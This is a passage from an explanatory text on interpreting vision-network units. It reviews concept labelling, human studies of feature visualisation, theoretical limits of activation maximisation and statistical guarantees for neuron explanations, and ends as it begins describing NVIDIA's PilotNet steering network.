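Suppose a unit's active region contains 60 pixels across the whole collection:

| Concept | Marked pixels | Pixels in both | Pixels in at least one | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100 | 40 | 120 | 0.33 |
| Fur | 90 | 55 | 95 | 0.58 |
| Grass | 200 | 5 | 255 | 0.02 |

The unit is named "fur". If nobody had marked fur in the images, the unit would have been called a dog detector, with a respectable score and nothing to indicate that a better name existed. Bau and colleagues also set a low threshold, counting a unit as a detector if its score was above 0.04.

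The score also works badly for mixed units. If a unit is active on 60 cat pixels and 60 car pixels, and 100 pixels are marked as cat, including those 60, its score for "cat" is 60 divided by 160, or 0.38. That is higher than the dog detector's score, even though half of the unit's active region is on cars.

### Testing a name with new images

Overlap with marked pixels is still an observation about existing photographs, so it can't separate things that always occur together. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, treat a name as a hypothesis and test it on images made for the purpose. Their method has three steps:

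1. Select: they keep only units with a clear preference. They divide the activation at the 99th percentile (the level that only 1% of the images exceed) by the median activation, and drop the unit if the ratio is below a threshold, usually 10. For each remaining unit they take the 20 images that activate it most.
2. Hypothesise: they crop each image to the region that activated the unit and group similar crops together. An image-text model such as CLIP then picks the two best names for each group from a fixed list. A unit that responds to cats and cars can therefore get names for both.
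3. Verify: they give each name to an image generator as a prompt and run the resulting images through the network. The activation rate is the share of these images that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the original photographs did.

For one unit in ResNet-18, the second step produced the names "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26% for the beards and 98% for the coat. Ji and colleagues conclude that the first name is probably wrong. Still, only 1% of the original photographs pass the same threshold, so 26% is high for a supposedly irrelevant feature. Perhaps the generator often gave the bearded animals curly coats as well.

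For ResNet-50, the names from this method had an average activation rate of 86%. Names from Network Dissection averaged 45%, and those from CLIP-Dissect, which matches units to words using CLIP, averaged up to 58%. Part of this lead arises because the method discards names with a below-average activation rate and then recalculates the average. Without the verification step, the average was 73%, still well ahead of the other methods. Ji and colleagues also tested two copies of the smaller ResNet-18. Names averaged 84% for the copy trained on photographs of places but 75% for the one trained on satellite images, partly because the generator's pictures looked quite different from real aerial photographs.

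A high activation rate shows that pictures of the named thing are enough to activate the unit, but other pictures might activate it too. The name "cat" could pass this test for the cat-and-car unit, and "dog fur" could pass for a unit that responds to any fur. To find out whether a name is too narrow, we must also test images that it excludes, like the spoon. The generator also brings back an old problem, because it learned from photographs and will tend to draw a curly coat on a dog.

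Ji and colleagues also checked whether the network used a unit as its name suggested. When they switched off a ResNet-50 unit that responded mainly to cats' eyes, accuracy fell mostly on cat classes. This would be hard to explain if the unit detected, for example, round shiny objects in general.

### When the missing thing matters

All the names so far describe something that is present in the picture. But filters have negative weights too, so a unit can also respond to the absence of something. Imagine a unit that takes the activation of a car-body detector, subtracts twice the activation of a wheel detector and applies a ReLU:

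| Image | Car body | Wheel | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with wheels | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Car body without wheels | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Empty street | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generated image for this unit would show a car body, and so would its top dataset examples. A reader would probably name the unit "car body", although it stays inactive for nearly every car on the road. The missing wheels are a clue, but they are easy to overlook because the pictures also lack trees, people and countless other things. The diversity term wouldn't help, since any image with a wheel in it would activate the unit less.

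Network Dissection can't assign the right name either, because nobody marks the pixels where a wheel is missing. The activation rate would at least show that something was wrong with the name "car body", because most images generated from that prompt would include wheels and leave the unit inactive, but we wouldn't know why the name had failed.

One way to find the missing concept is to reverse activation maximisation. *Feature Visualization* notes that optimisation can also produce a very negative example, an image that drives the activation as low as possible. For this unit, that image would show wheels. The program has to minimise the value before the ReLU, because the ReLU sets every negative value to zero and leaves no gradient to follow. Another way is to remove only the wheels from a photograph of a car and compare the unit's activations before and after.

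*SALVE* found an effect of this kind in a real network. Suppressing the tower feature slightly improved accuracy on chain saws, and strengthening it had the opposite effect. The network had apparently learned to treat a tower as evidence against a chain saw. An image generated for the chain-saw class would contain neither a tower nor a giraffe, and we could not tell from the image alone which absence mattered.

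## Whether the pictures help people predict a network's responses

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be better at predicting which of two new images activates the unit more. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this improvement explanation utility:

$$\text{utility}=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{with explanation})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

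Guessing at random between two images gives 50% accuracy. The second term can be higher, because people may guess that a network responds to the main object in a photograph rather than to the sky behind it.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to measure whether activation maximisation helps people predict the activations of units inside a network, eleven years after the method was introduced. In a typical trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel in GoogLeNet, nine that activated it very weakly, and two new photographs. One of the new photographs was among the channel's strongest dataset examples and the other among its weakest, and the participant had to pick the strong one. The reference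 images were either generated with the 2017 method from *Feature Visualization* or were other photographs from ImageNet. Borowski and colleagues included the reference photographs as a simple baseline and expected the generated images to beat them.

In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with photographs. Both kinds of picture helped a lot, since people were close to chance without them. With photographs, they were also more confident in their correct answers and gave them about 3.7 seconds faster.

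A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of references:

| References | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strong, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

The first two rows describe the same set-up, but generated images score ten points lower in the second. The 82% in the paper's abstract is therefore the higher of two estimates. The third row, with one picture per unit, is closer to how articles often present feature visualisation.

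The second experiment also compared people who knew about convolutional networks with people who did not. Borowski and colleagues expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference. They could have missed a modest difference because they tested so few people.

Another concern was that published pictures might come from unusually clear units. In the first experiment, participants did only slightly better on channels hand-picked as easy to interpret, most of them by Olah and colleagues, than on random ones, and this difference was not significant either. Photographs helped participants more than generated images did for both groups of channels.

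Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the generated images were, and a few found them exhausting. Channels seemed easier when their reference images showed clear shapes or parts of objects. For other channels, Borowski and colleagues could not work out how people had succeeded, and were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image".

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how networks handle natural images. They add that supporters of generated images had considered it a strength that these images aren't limited to what real photographs can show, because this was supposed to reveal more precisely what a unit responds to. If it does, it should also have helped people predict the unit's responses to photographs.

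This is a fair reply for anyone who only wants to predict responses to ordinary photographs. But people can also do well on the task with a wrong idea of what the unit detects. If the unit in Molnar's example responds only to the dog, someone who concludes that it detects tennis balls will still choose correctly whenever the strong test photograph contains both. A generated image that shows only the dog is more accurate, but it won't help people score higher on those photographs.

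### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Reviewers and audiences raised similar points, which led Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues to run a second study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They reasoned that people who know what causes a unit's response should be able to predict how it changes when part of the image is hidden.

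For each trial they took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a plain square, 90 pixels wide, covering part of it. They placed the square to make the activation as low as possible in one copy and as high as possible in the other. The participant had to choose the copy with the higher activation. For the dog unit, covering the ball would hardly change the activation, while covering the dog would lower it a lot. A generated image that isolates the dog should therefore help participants more than photographs that show both the dog and the ball.

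The study involved 323 crowdsourced participants, and its main analysis covers 50 people in each of five conditions. Accuracy was 67% with generated images and 60% with no references. It was 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and generated images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. All four kinds of reference were significantly better than no references, but the differences among the four were not significant.

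The paper's two first authors also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. Some rules of thumb that used no references did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied patch of pixels.

These results count against the claim that generated images give people a better understanding of causes than photographs do. The claim assumes that the image contains only what drives the unit and that people can see this from the image. The experiment tests both assumptions together, so it does not show which one fails. A generated image could be accurate and still mislead people, as the edge filter's grey middle pixel could. The margins of error were three to five points, so the study could have missed a small advantage but is unlikely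 to have missed a large one.

Zimmermann and colleagues point out that squares of a fixed size cannot precisely cover the important part of an image. One of their squares would cover about a sixth of GoogLeNet's usual 224-by-224 input. A square covering a dog's eye would often hide much of the face too, so the task could not test whether someone knew if the eye or the face mattered. Accuracy varied widely between units. People did well on a channel that seemed to respond to yellow and black, and scored below chance on one in an early layer. They tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

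### Less extreme images and larger networks

Both studies used images with extreme activations to find out how much the pictures could help at best. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) also made the task of choosing between two photographs harder. For two versions of ResNet-50, they replaced the strongest test images with ones at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations and made the weak test images less extreme too.

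Accuracy fell close to chance when the references were generated images. It also dropped sharply with photographs, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. People had apparently learned to recognise the few images that activate a unit most strongly without learning much about how it responds to other images.

This version of the task would be unfair if the strongest activations came from a separate kind of image, because the reference images would then show something different from the test images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel checked for this and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. That makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out, because image content can change gradually as activation rises, as it did from green courts to a tennis ball in Zhou and colleagues' images.

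The 2023 study mainly aimed to find out whether larger networks are easier to interpret. This was plausible because a larger network has more units, so it may rely less on superposition, and because networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested 767 units from nine networks on more than 1,900 people. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

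Scale made no practical difference to people's scores. With photographs as references, they scored around 80% for all nine networks. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs were slightly harder. With generated images, people tended to score lower on networks that classified photographs more accurately.

Part of that decline may be due to the method of generating images, which researchers had mostly tuned on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network but could not revisit every other choice. They generated no images for vision transformers because they found no generally accepted method. In all the other networks, photographs were more helpful than generated images. The gap was smaller for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, whose generated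 images were significantly more helpful than those for the ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the earlier explanation of why generated images fill with noise.

The 2023 paper estimates that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. It would also be slow, since participants in a study for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* needed 25 minutes on average for only two sparse features, one for bare branches and one for water. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaces the participants with an automatic measure of how similar images look. The measure's scores correlate well with people's results, so it is useful for screening large numbers of units. But it cannot show that a new kind of picture helps people unless someone checks it against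 people again.

### Newer ways of generating images

All the generated images in these three studies came from versions of the 2017 method. Fel and colleagues tested its successor MACO, which fixes the strength of each spatial frequency, with a version of the occlusion task. They analysed answers from 174 people, after excluding 17 others who scored significantly below chance. Each person saw MACO images, 2017-style images or no references, and answered questions about three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

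In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the squares as in the 2021 study. People who saw no references were right 83% of the time, because one square often covered only background. For the main study, they moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

People did significantly better with MACO images than with 2017-style images or no references. Compared with no references, MACO images raised the log-odds of a right answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) by 0.92, or by 0.69 in a version that faded out the less important parts of each picture. For someone who would be right 60% of the time without help, these increases would raise accuracy to about 79% and 75%.

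The 2017 method was not significantly better than no references, but the reported differences imply that it added about 0.26 in log-odds, which would raise a person's score from 60% to 66%. This is close to the rise from 60% to 67% in the 2021 study, so the two studies agree more closely than their significance tests suggest.

MACO's result is the best evidence so far that better generated images can help people more, but Fel and colleagues tested only output units, for classes such as peacock and hot dog. A participant who recognised the class could choose the copy in which that object was easier to see, and most units inside a network don't come with a class name. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which reports the same study, suggests repeating it with meaningful directions instead of individual units. The study also had no condition with photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO's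 images help more than photographs, which beat the older method.

Görgün and colleagues ran a similar occlusion test with 42 people, this time including units inside ResNet50:

| Method | Class outputs | Units inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 90% | 87% |
| MACO | 93% | 89% |
| VITAL | 100% | 95% |

VITAL, Görgün and colleagues' own method, came first among these three, but the questions may have been too easy. The 2017 method scored 87% on inner units in this study and 67% in the 2021 study. The different networks could explain the gap, but Fel and colleagues' pilot suggests that people could also have answered many of the questions without any pictures. Görgün and colleagues don't report scores without pictures, or with photographs as references, that would settle this. The sample was also small. The percentages for class outputs are consistent with each person answering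 one question per method, and if so, MACO beat the 2017 method by a single answer.

In a separate study, 58 people rated VITAL's images as better matches for a class name or a set of photographs than images from other methods. When they described class images in their own words, their descriptions were also closer to the real class names for VITAL's images. These results show that VITAL's images are easier to recognise, but the study did not test whether people can predict what the network will do.

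### Right answers without understanding

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a problem with the task of choosing between two photographs. Participants see weakly activating references as well as strong ones, so they can sometimes answer by elimination. If the weak references all show corn and so does one of the test images, the other is probably the right answer, whatever the unit detects.

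To measure the effect, they replaced the strong references with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about it, so people should have scored 50%. People scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, both significantly above chance. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the 2023 study, at 83% compared with the transformer's 80%, but the transformer's score was further above its own baseline, by about 27 points compared with 23.

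Elimination probably also raised some scores in Borowski and colleagues' study. But it cannot explain the whole advantage of photographs over generated images, because people also did better with photographs when they saw a single strong reference and no weak ones.

Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. In one, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. Colin and colleagues analysed answers from 377 people about sparse features from six vision transformers. For the clicks, a score of 50 means that the person clicked on a spot with only average influence on the feature, and 100 means the most influential spot:

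| Network | Training | Score for clicks |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | Labelled photographs | 80 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 80 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 80 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71 |

The four general-purpose networks at the bottom all scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size. The descriptions gave a similar result. As in the 2023 study, more capable networks were no easier to understand, although six networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The scores also depend on an attribution method that estimates where each feature responds. When Colin and colleagues used a different method, every score fell by 6 to 14 points, but the order stayed broadly the same.

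Networks whose features responded to small, well-defined areas scored higher. The 2023 study found no reliable pattern of this kind among individual units. Both results could be right, because the two studies used different tasks and the 2023 study compared units rather than whole networks.

Participants in the 2026 study saw a MACO image, nine photographs and nine heatmaps together, so the results do not show how much the MACO image contributed. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to how well they understood a feature. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed less for DINOv2 than for any other network.

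## Whether the pictures describe how real photographs are processed

A low score in an experiment with people can be due to the picture or to the person looking at it. Researchers can test a generated picture without people by checking whether a network processes it in the same way as the photographs it is supposed to explain. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised such a check and proved theorems about how much anyone can learn from a unit's maximum, however good the picture is.

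### Comparing activations layer by layer

Photographs of cats tend to show paws, whiskers and fur, so different cat photographs should activate many of the same units on the way to the "cat" output. If a generated image shows the features the network detects in those photographs, it should activate many of those units too. A high cat logit does not establish this, because an image can also produce a high logit through other units, as speckle does.

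Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on GoogLeNet, using images made for its output units. They chose output units because the training labels specify what each one should respond to, whereas nobody knows what a channel inside the network should respond to. They picked ten classes at random, used the 2017 method to generate ten images for each, and compared these images with photographs that the network had classified correctly.

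To compare two images, the researchers ranked all of a layer's activations for each image from lowest to highest and computed Spearman's rank correlation between the rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers averaged the correlations for three kinds of pairs: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a generated image with a photograph of its class. The largest layer has 802,816 activations, and they estimated that a full comparison of all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years.

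They then scaled the result for each layer:

$$\text{score}=\frac{s_{\text{generated}}-s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{different}}}$$

Suppose in some layer two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.30, a cat and an aeroplane have 0.20, and a generated cat and a cat photograph have 0.22. The score is (0.22 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20), or 0.2. A score of 1 would mean the generated cat is as similar to real cats as they are to each other, and a score of 0 would mean it is no more similar to them than an aeroplane is.

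The score was near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, then rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

The low scores in the earliest layers matter least, because activations there depend on exactly where each edge falls, which varies a lot even between two photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good picture could differ from photographs in such details. Their criticism is based on the later layers, where Olah and colleagues had described channels that detect parts of objects. A picture that explains how the network recognises cats should activate the same detectors in those layers as photographs of cats do.

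Generated images look strange, so they might fail the check only because they are unfamiliar to the network. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two baselines with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, and NINCO contains only objects that don't belong to any ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more similar to each other than the generated images were to ImageNet photographs. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't seem to explain the result. But this control compares unfamiliar photographs with each other, while the main check compares generated images with photographs. A closer control would compare two kinds of image, such as drawings of cats and photographs of cats.

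### Stronger activations and other networks

Borowski and colleagues also found that generated images almost always activated units about ten times as strongly as photographs did. Stopping the search early, at an activation level that photographs reach, produced pictures that had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. But stronger activation alone can't explain the low scores in the layer check, because multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten doesn't change their ranking.

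The tenfold difference doesn't hold in every case either. Görgün and colleagues compared generated images for 90 units in ResNet50 with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. In about 70% of the comparisons, the image from the 2017 method activated the unit less than the photograph did.

Görgün and colleagues also found that the mismatch persisted to the class outputs of ResNet50. The network assigned only 21% of the images from the 2017 method to the class they were meant to show. The researchers then mapped the activations just before the output in two dimensions for five breeds of dog. The photographs formed five separate clusters, while the 2017 images for all five breeds landed at a single point away from any of them.

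VITAL's images landed in the middle of the right clusters, as expected, because VITAL matches the activations of real photographs. A good score on the layer check would therefore be weaker evidence for VITAL than for a method that doesn't aim for that match. Images from DeepInversion, another method, also landed in the right clusters, but Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognise a dog in them. An image can therefore produce activations like those of photographs without being much use to a person.

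### What the check can show

A low score is evidence that the generated image and the photographs reach the output by different routes. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This conclusion is broader than their experiment, which covered ten classes, one network and one way of generating images. The experiment also covered only the output layer, while most published pictures show channels inside the network.

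A picture can also fail the check and still correctly show what activates a unit. An image with twenty cat's eyes and no cat would activate many layers differently from a photograph, but it could still show that eyes raise the cat score. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues say that their own method, by favouring natural images, may hide evidence that the model uses but that doesn't look natural.

Passing the test doesn't show that a picture is right either, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and that a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic generated picture of a cow on grass would pass, but it wouldn't show that the cow is irrelevant. A unit's top dataset examples would also pass, even if they were misleading, because they are real photographs.

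### What the extremes leave open

A better method of generating images might get a higher score, but the theorems concern a limit that would remain even if the method worked perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues assume that pixel values and activations both lie between 0 and 1, and that the program finds the images with the highest and lowest possible activations. The reader then knows those two images and their activations. The theorems concern how well any rule, used by a person or a computer, can predict a new image's activation from this information.

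A reader who always predicts the value halfway between the lowest and highest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller error if the reader knows only that the function is a neural network. They do this by finding two functions that have the same lowest and highest activations, produced by the same images, but differ greatly on other images.

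Here is such a pair for an image with a single pixel, $x$:

| Pixel | $x^8$ | $1-(1-x)^8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.00002 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.99998 |
| 1 (white) | 1 | 1 |

A unit that computes $x^8$ is almost inactive unless the pixel is nearly white, while one that computes $1-(1-x)^8$ is almost fully active unless the pixel is nearly black. Visualising either unit gives a white pixel for the maximum and a black one for the minimum. A reader can't tell from these pictures whether mid-grey gives an activation closer to the maximum or to the minimum, and any prediction for mid-grey will be wrong by at least 0.496 for one of the two units.

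A large enough network with ReLUs can compute the pairs of functions in the proof exactly, because they consist of straight segments. For one pixel, a single ReLU per function is enough. For example, $\max(0,2x-1)$ and $1-\max(0,1-2x)$ both rise from 0 at black to 1 at white, but at mid-grey the first gives 0 and the second gives 1.

### How much knowing the type of function helps

The pair above is possible because the reader knows so little about the function. Geirhos and colleagues therefore worked through a series of assumptions and asked for each whether the reader could reliably predict the exact activation of a new image, an approximate value, or just which extreme it is closer to:

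| What the reader knows about the function | Exact value | Approximate value | Closer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a network that minimises the average loss on some data | No | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate (Lipschitz) | No | No | Only if the rate is small |
| It consists of linear pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No | No |
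| It only ever rises, or only ever falls, as pixels get brighter (monotonic) | No | No | No |
| It never goes above the straight line between two of its points (convex) | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant (affine) | No | No | No |
| It is an affine function of one pixel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The assumption about minimising the loss doesn't restrict the data, which can follow any pattern, including one invented to produce an awkward function. This row therefore doesn't show what happens when someone trains a network on photographs.

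To see the effect of a limited rate of change, suppose an image has one pixel, and the activation is 0 when it is black and 1 when it is white. If the activation can change by at most 1 per unit of brightness, it must follow a straight line, so mid-grey gives 0.5. With a maximum rate of 1.2, mid-grey gives between 0.4 and 0.6, and with a maximum rate of 2, it can give anything from 0 to 1. Adversarial examples suggest that activations in ordinary image networks can change too quickly for the values at two images to narrow down the values between them.

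Knowing that the function is convex would rule out $1-(1-x)^8$ in the example above. But $x$ and $x^{1000}$ are both convex and share both extremes. For a pixel of 0.99, they give 0.99 and 0.00004.

An affine function of several pixels is about as simple as a unit can be, but even here the extremes are not enough. Take an image of two pixels, $x$ and $y$:

| Pixels $(x,y)$ | $0.9x+0.1y$ | $0.1x+0.9y$ |
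|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both functions have their minimum when the pixels are black and their maximum when the pixels are white. In the maximising image, every pixel with a positive weight is fully white, however small the weight, so the image shows which pixels raise the activation but not which matter most. Geirhos and colleagues use a different pair of functions in their proof, and they wrongly treat a minimum at (0, 0) as enough to identify the function. The example shows that it isn't enough, but the entries in the table are still correct.

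Limiting the image's overall size would solve the problem for this pair. If the squares of the pixel values may add up to at most 1, the best images are about (0.99, 0.11) and (0.11, 0.99), with each pixel's brightness in proportion to its weight. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation can help in this way with affine functions. However, it is not guaranteed to help with networks in general, because two networks can share the same best image under any regulariser and still respond differently to other images.

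If simple functions are easier to predict, people should score higher on units that behave more like affine functions. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units for which Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) had measured people's scores. An affine unit's gradient never changes direction, so they ran gradient ascent from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. People scored somewhat higher on units whose gradient turned less in the first steps (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and score). But a measure of how straight the whole path was had almost no relation to people's scores, and Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

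### From possible functions to trained networks

A "No" in the table means that, apart from a few special cases, every function in the class has a counterpart with the same visualisation, and no single rule predicts both reliably. Predictions can still succeed for a particular network, and people do predict activations from generated images better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues say this is consistent with their theorems because a reader's way of interpreting pictures may happen to suit the units in question, though they think the reader cannot know this in advance.

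The theorems also measure a rule by its largest error on any possible image, including speckle that no camera would record. A rule that was right about every photograph but wrong about one speckled image would fail. So the theorems rule out a general guarantee based on the extremes alone, but they don't measure how often pictures of trained networks mislead people. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but leave open how often training on real data produces them.

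Measurements in a trained network suggest that the gap between the extremes and everything else is a practical problem too. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off each channel of a ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how this changed the network's loss and accuracy on ImageNet photographs. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly they activated the channel:

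| Photographs included | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The channel has nearly eight times as much effect on a photograph in the top 0.2% as on an average one, but these photographs are so few that they account for very little of its total effect. Channels in the network's last stage were more selective, with the top 10% of photographs accounting for 39% of their effect. The total effect counts every change, whether it helped or harmed the network's answer, so it doesn't measure how useful a channel is for each photograph.

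Photographs that activate a channel weakly can also show different things from those that activate it most. Channel 136 in the last stage responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. A picture made to maximise its activation would probably leave out the dogs and make the channel look like a snow detector.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit with a weighted list of concepts, chosen to fit its activations across their whole range. For channel 136, the list begins with "snowmobile" (weight 2.78), "ski" (2.60) and "sled" (1.97). To test such lists, they used an image-text model to judge how likely each concept was to be present in new photographs, then predicted the activations from the weights. For ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.12 for names from Network Dissection and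 0.19 for those from CLIP-Dissect. The lists are clearly better than the names, but they still leave most of the variation unexplained.

### Guarantees for names tested on photographs

Researchers can prove guarantees when they measure a unit's activations on a random sample of photographs instead of relying on its extreme activations. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) prove such guarantees for methods that, like Network Dissection, compare a unit with a list of concepts and choose the best match. They assume that the list is finite and that the photographs are drawn independently at random from the population of interest.

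The simplest measure of a match is accuracy. Count a unit as "on" for the photographs that activate it most and "off" for the rest. A concept's accuracy is then the share of photographs in which the unit is on and the concept is present, or the unit is off and the concept is absent. Let $n$ be the number of photographs, $m$ the number of concepts and $\delta$ the accepted risk of being wrong. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the measured accuracy of every concept on the list is within

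$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy in the population. With 10,000 photographs, 1,000 concepts and a 5% risk, $r$ is about 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The measured accuracy of the chosen concept may be up to 2.3 points too high, and that of the best concept up to 2.3 points too low. The choice is therefore at most 4.6 points worse than the best concept on the list. Longer lists cost little: with 20,000 concepts, $r$ rises only to 2.6 points.

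A guarantee about accuracy is less useful for rare concepts. In one of the simulations by Yan and colleagues, the unit is on for 5% of photographs, while the concept appears in only 0.1% of them. In a typical sample of 10,000, 500 photographs would activate the unit and ten would contain the concept, nine of them among the 500. Applying their formulas with 1,000 concepts and a 5% risk gives:

| Measure | Value | Photographs that count | Margin |
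|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 10,000 | ±2 points |
| Precision: how many of the photographs that activate the unit contain the concept | 1.8% | 500 | ±10 points |
| Intersection over union | 1.8% | 501 | ±10 points |
| Recall: how many of the photographs with the concept activate the unit | 90% | 10 | ±73 points |

The accuracy is high and precisely measured, but only because the unit is inactive and the concept is absent in most photographs. More than 98% of the photographs that activate the unit don't contain the concept, so the concept would be a poor name for the unit. The 90% recall is based on only ten photographs, and its margin of error is so wide that the figure is almost uninformative. A researcher would need many more examples of the concept to estimate recall precisely.

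Yan and colleagues also measured how much a unit's name depends on which photographs are in the sample. They resampled the collection 100 times, allowing repeats, and named every unit afresh each time. For ResNet-50, a unit's most common name came up in 79% of the runs with Network Dissection and 67% with CLIP-Dissect. For ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, it came up in only 28% of the runs with Network Dissection.

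They suggest reporting a set of likely names instead of a single one, and they calculate a minimum probability that the set contains the right name. That minimum holds only if the right name is on the list and beats every other name by a known margin. The calculation also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same photographs. If those photographs are unrepresentative, the runs can agree on a wrong name.

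These guarantees are compatible with the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues because they use activations from thousands of photographs instead of two extreme images, and concern average agreement across a population instead of the error on every possible image. They don't ensure a full explanation, since the best name on a list may still be a bad description. Yan and colleagues give the example of a unit in a chest X-ray model that supposedly represents cloudy areas of the lung but responds to a hospital's markings. If the cloudy areas and the markings always appear together in the population, a larger sample won't show which of them the unit responds to.

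### Using pictures to form hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. They also advise combining the pictures with other methods, including dataset examples, and running the layer check on any new way of generating them. In separate experiments, they showed that whoever controls a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its responses to photographs. They therefore consider the pictures unreliable for outside auditors, such as regulators, who did not train the network.

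A picture can be much less reliable and still be useful for exploration. If the image for "cat" is full of pointed ears, a researcher can cover the ears in a random sample of cat photographs and measure how far the cat logit falls. The result will be informative even if the picture was misleading, because it comes from the photographs.

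## Finding which parts of the road a driving network uses

Engineers have visualised driving networks since about 2015, mostly with activation maps and attribution. Much of this work is on end-to-end driving models, which map camera images directly to a steering command or a planned path.

### NVIDIA's steering network

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network at NVIDIA to steer a car using one front-facing camera. NVIDIA later named it PilotNet. It has a fixed layer that normalises the image, five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It has about 250,000 parameters, far fewer than GoogLeNet's 6.8 million. It outputs a single number, $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres. The number is zero for straight ahead, negative for left turns and positive for right turns, so a left turn with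 a radius of 50 metres is −0.02.

The training labels came only from human steering, and nobody labelled lane markings or road edges. The group had collected about 72 hours of driving by March 2016 and used only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane. Careful drivers rarely stray, so these frames don't show how to recover from a mistake. The group therefore added images that made the car appear shifted or rotated, and paired each with a command that would bring it back within two seconds. On a typical drive near NVIDIA's office in New Jersey, the system steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

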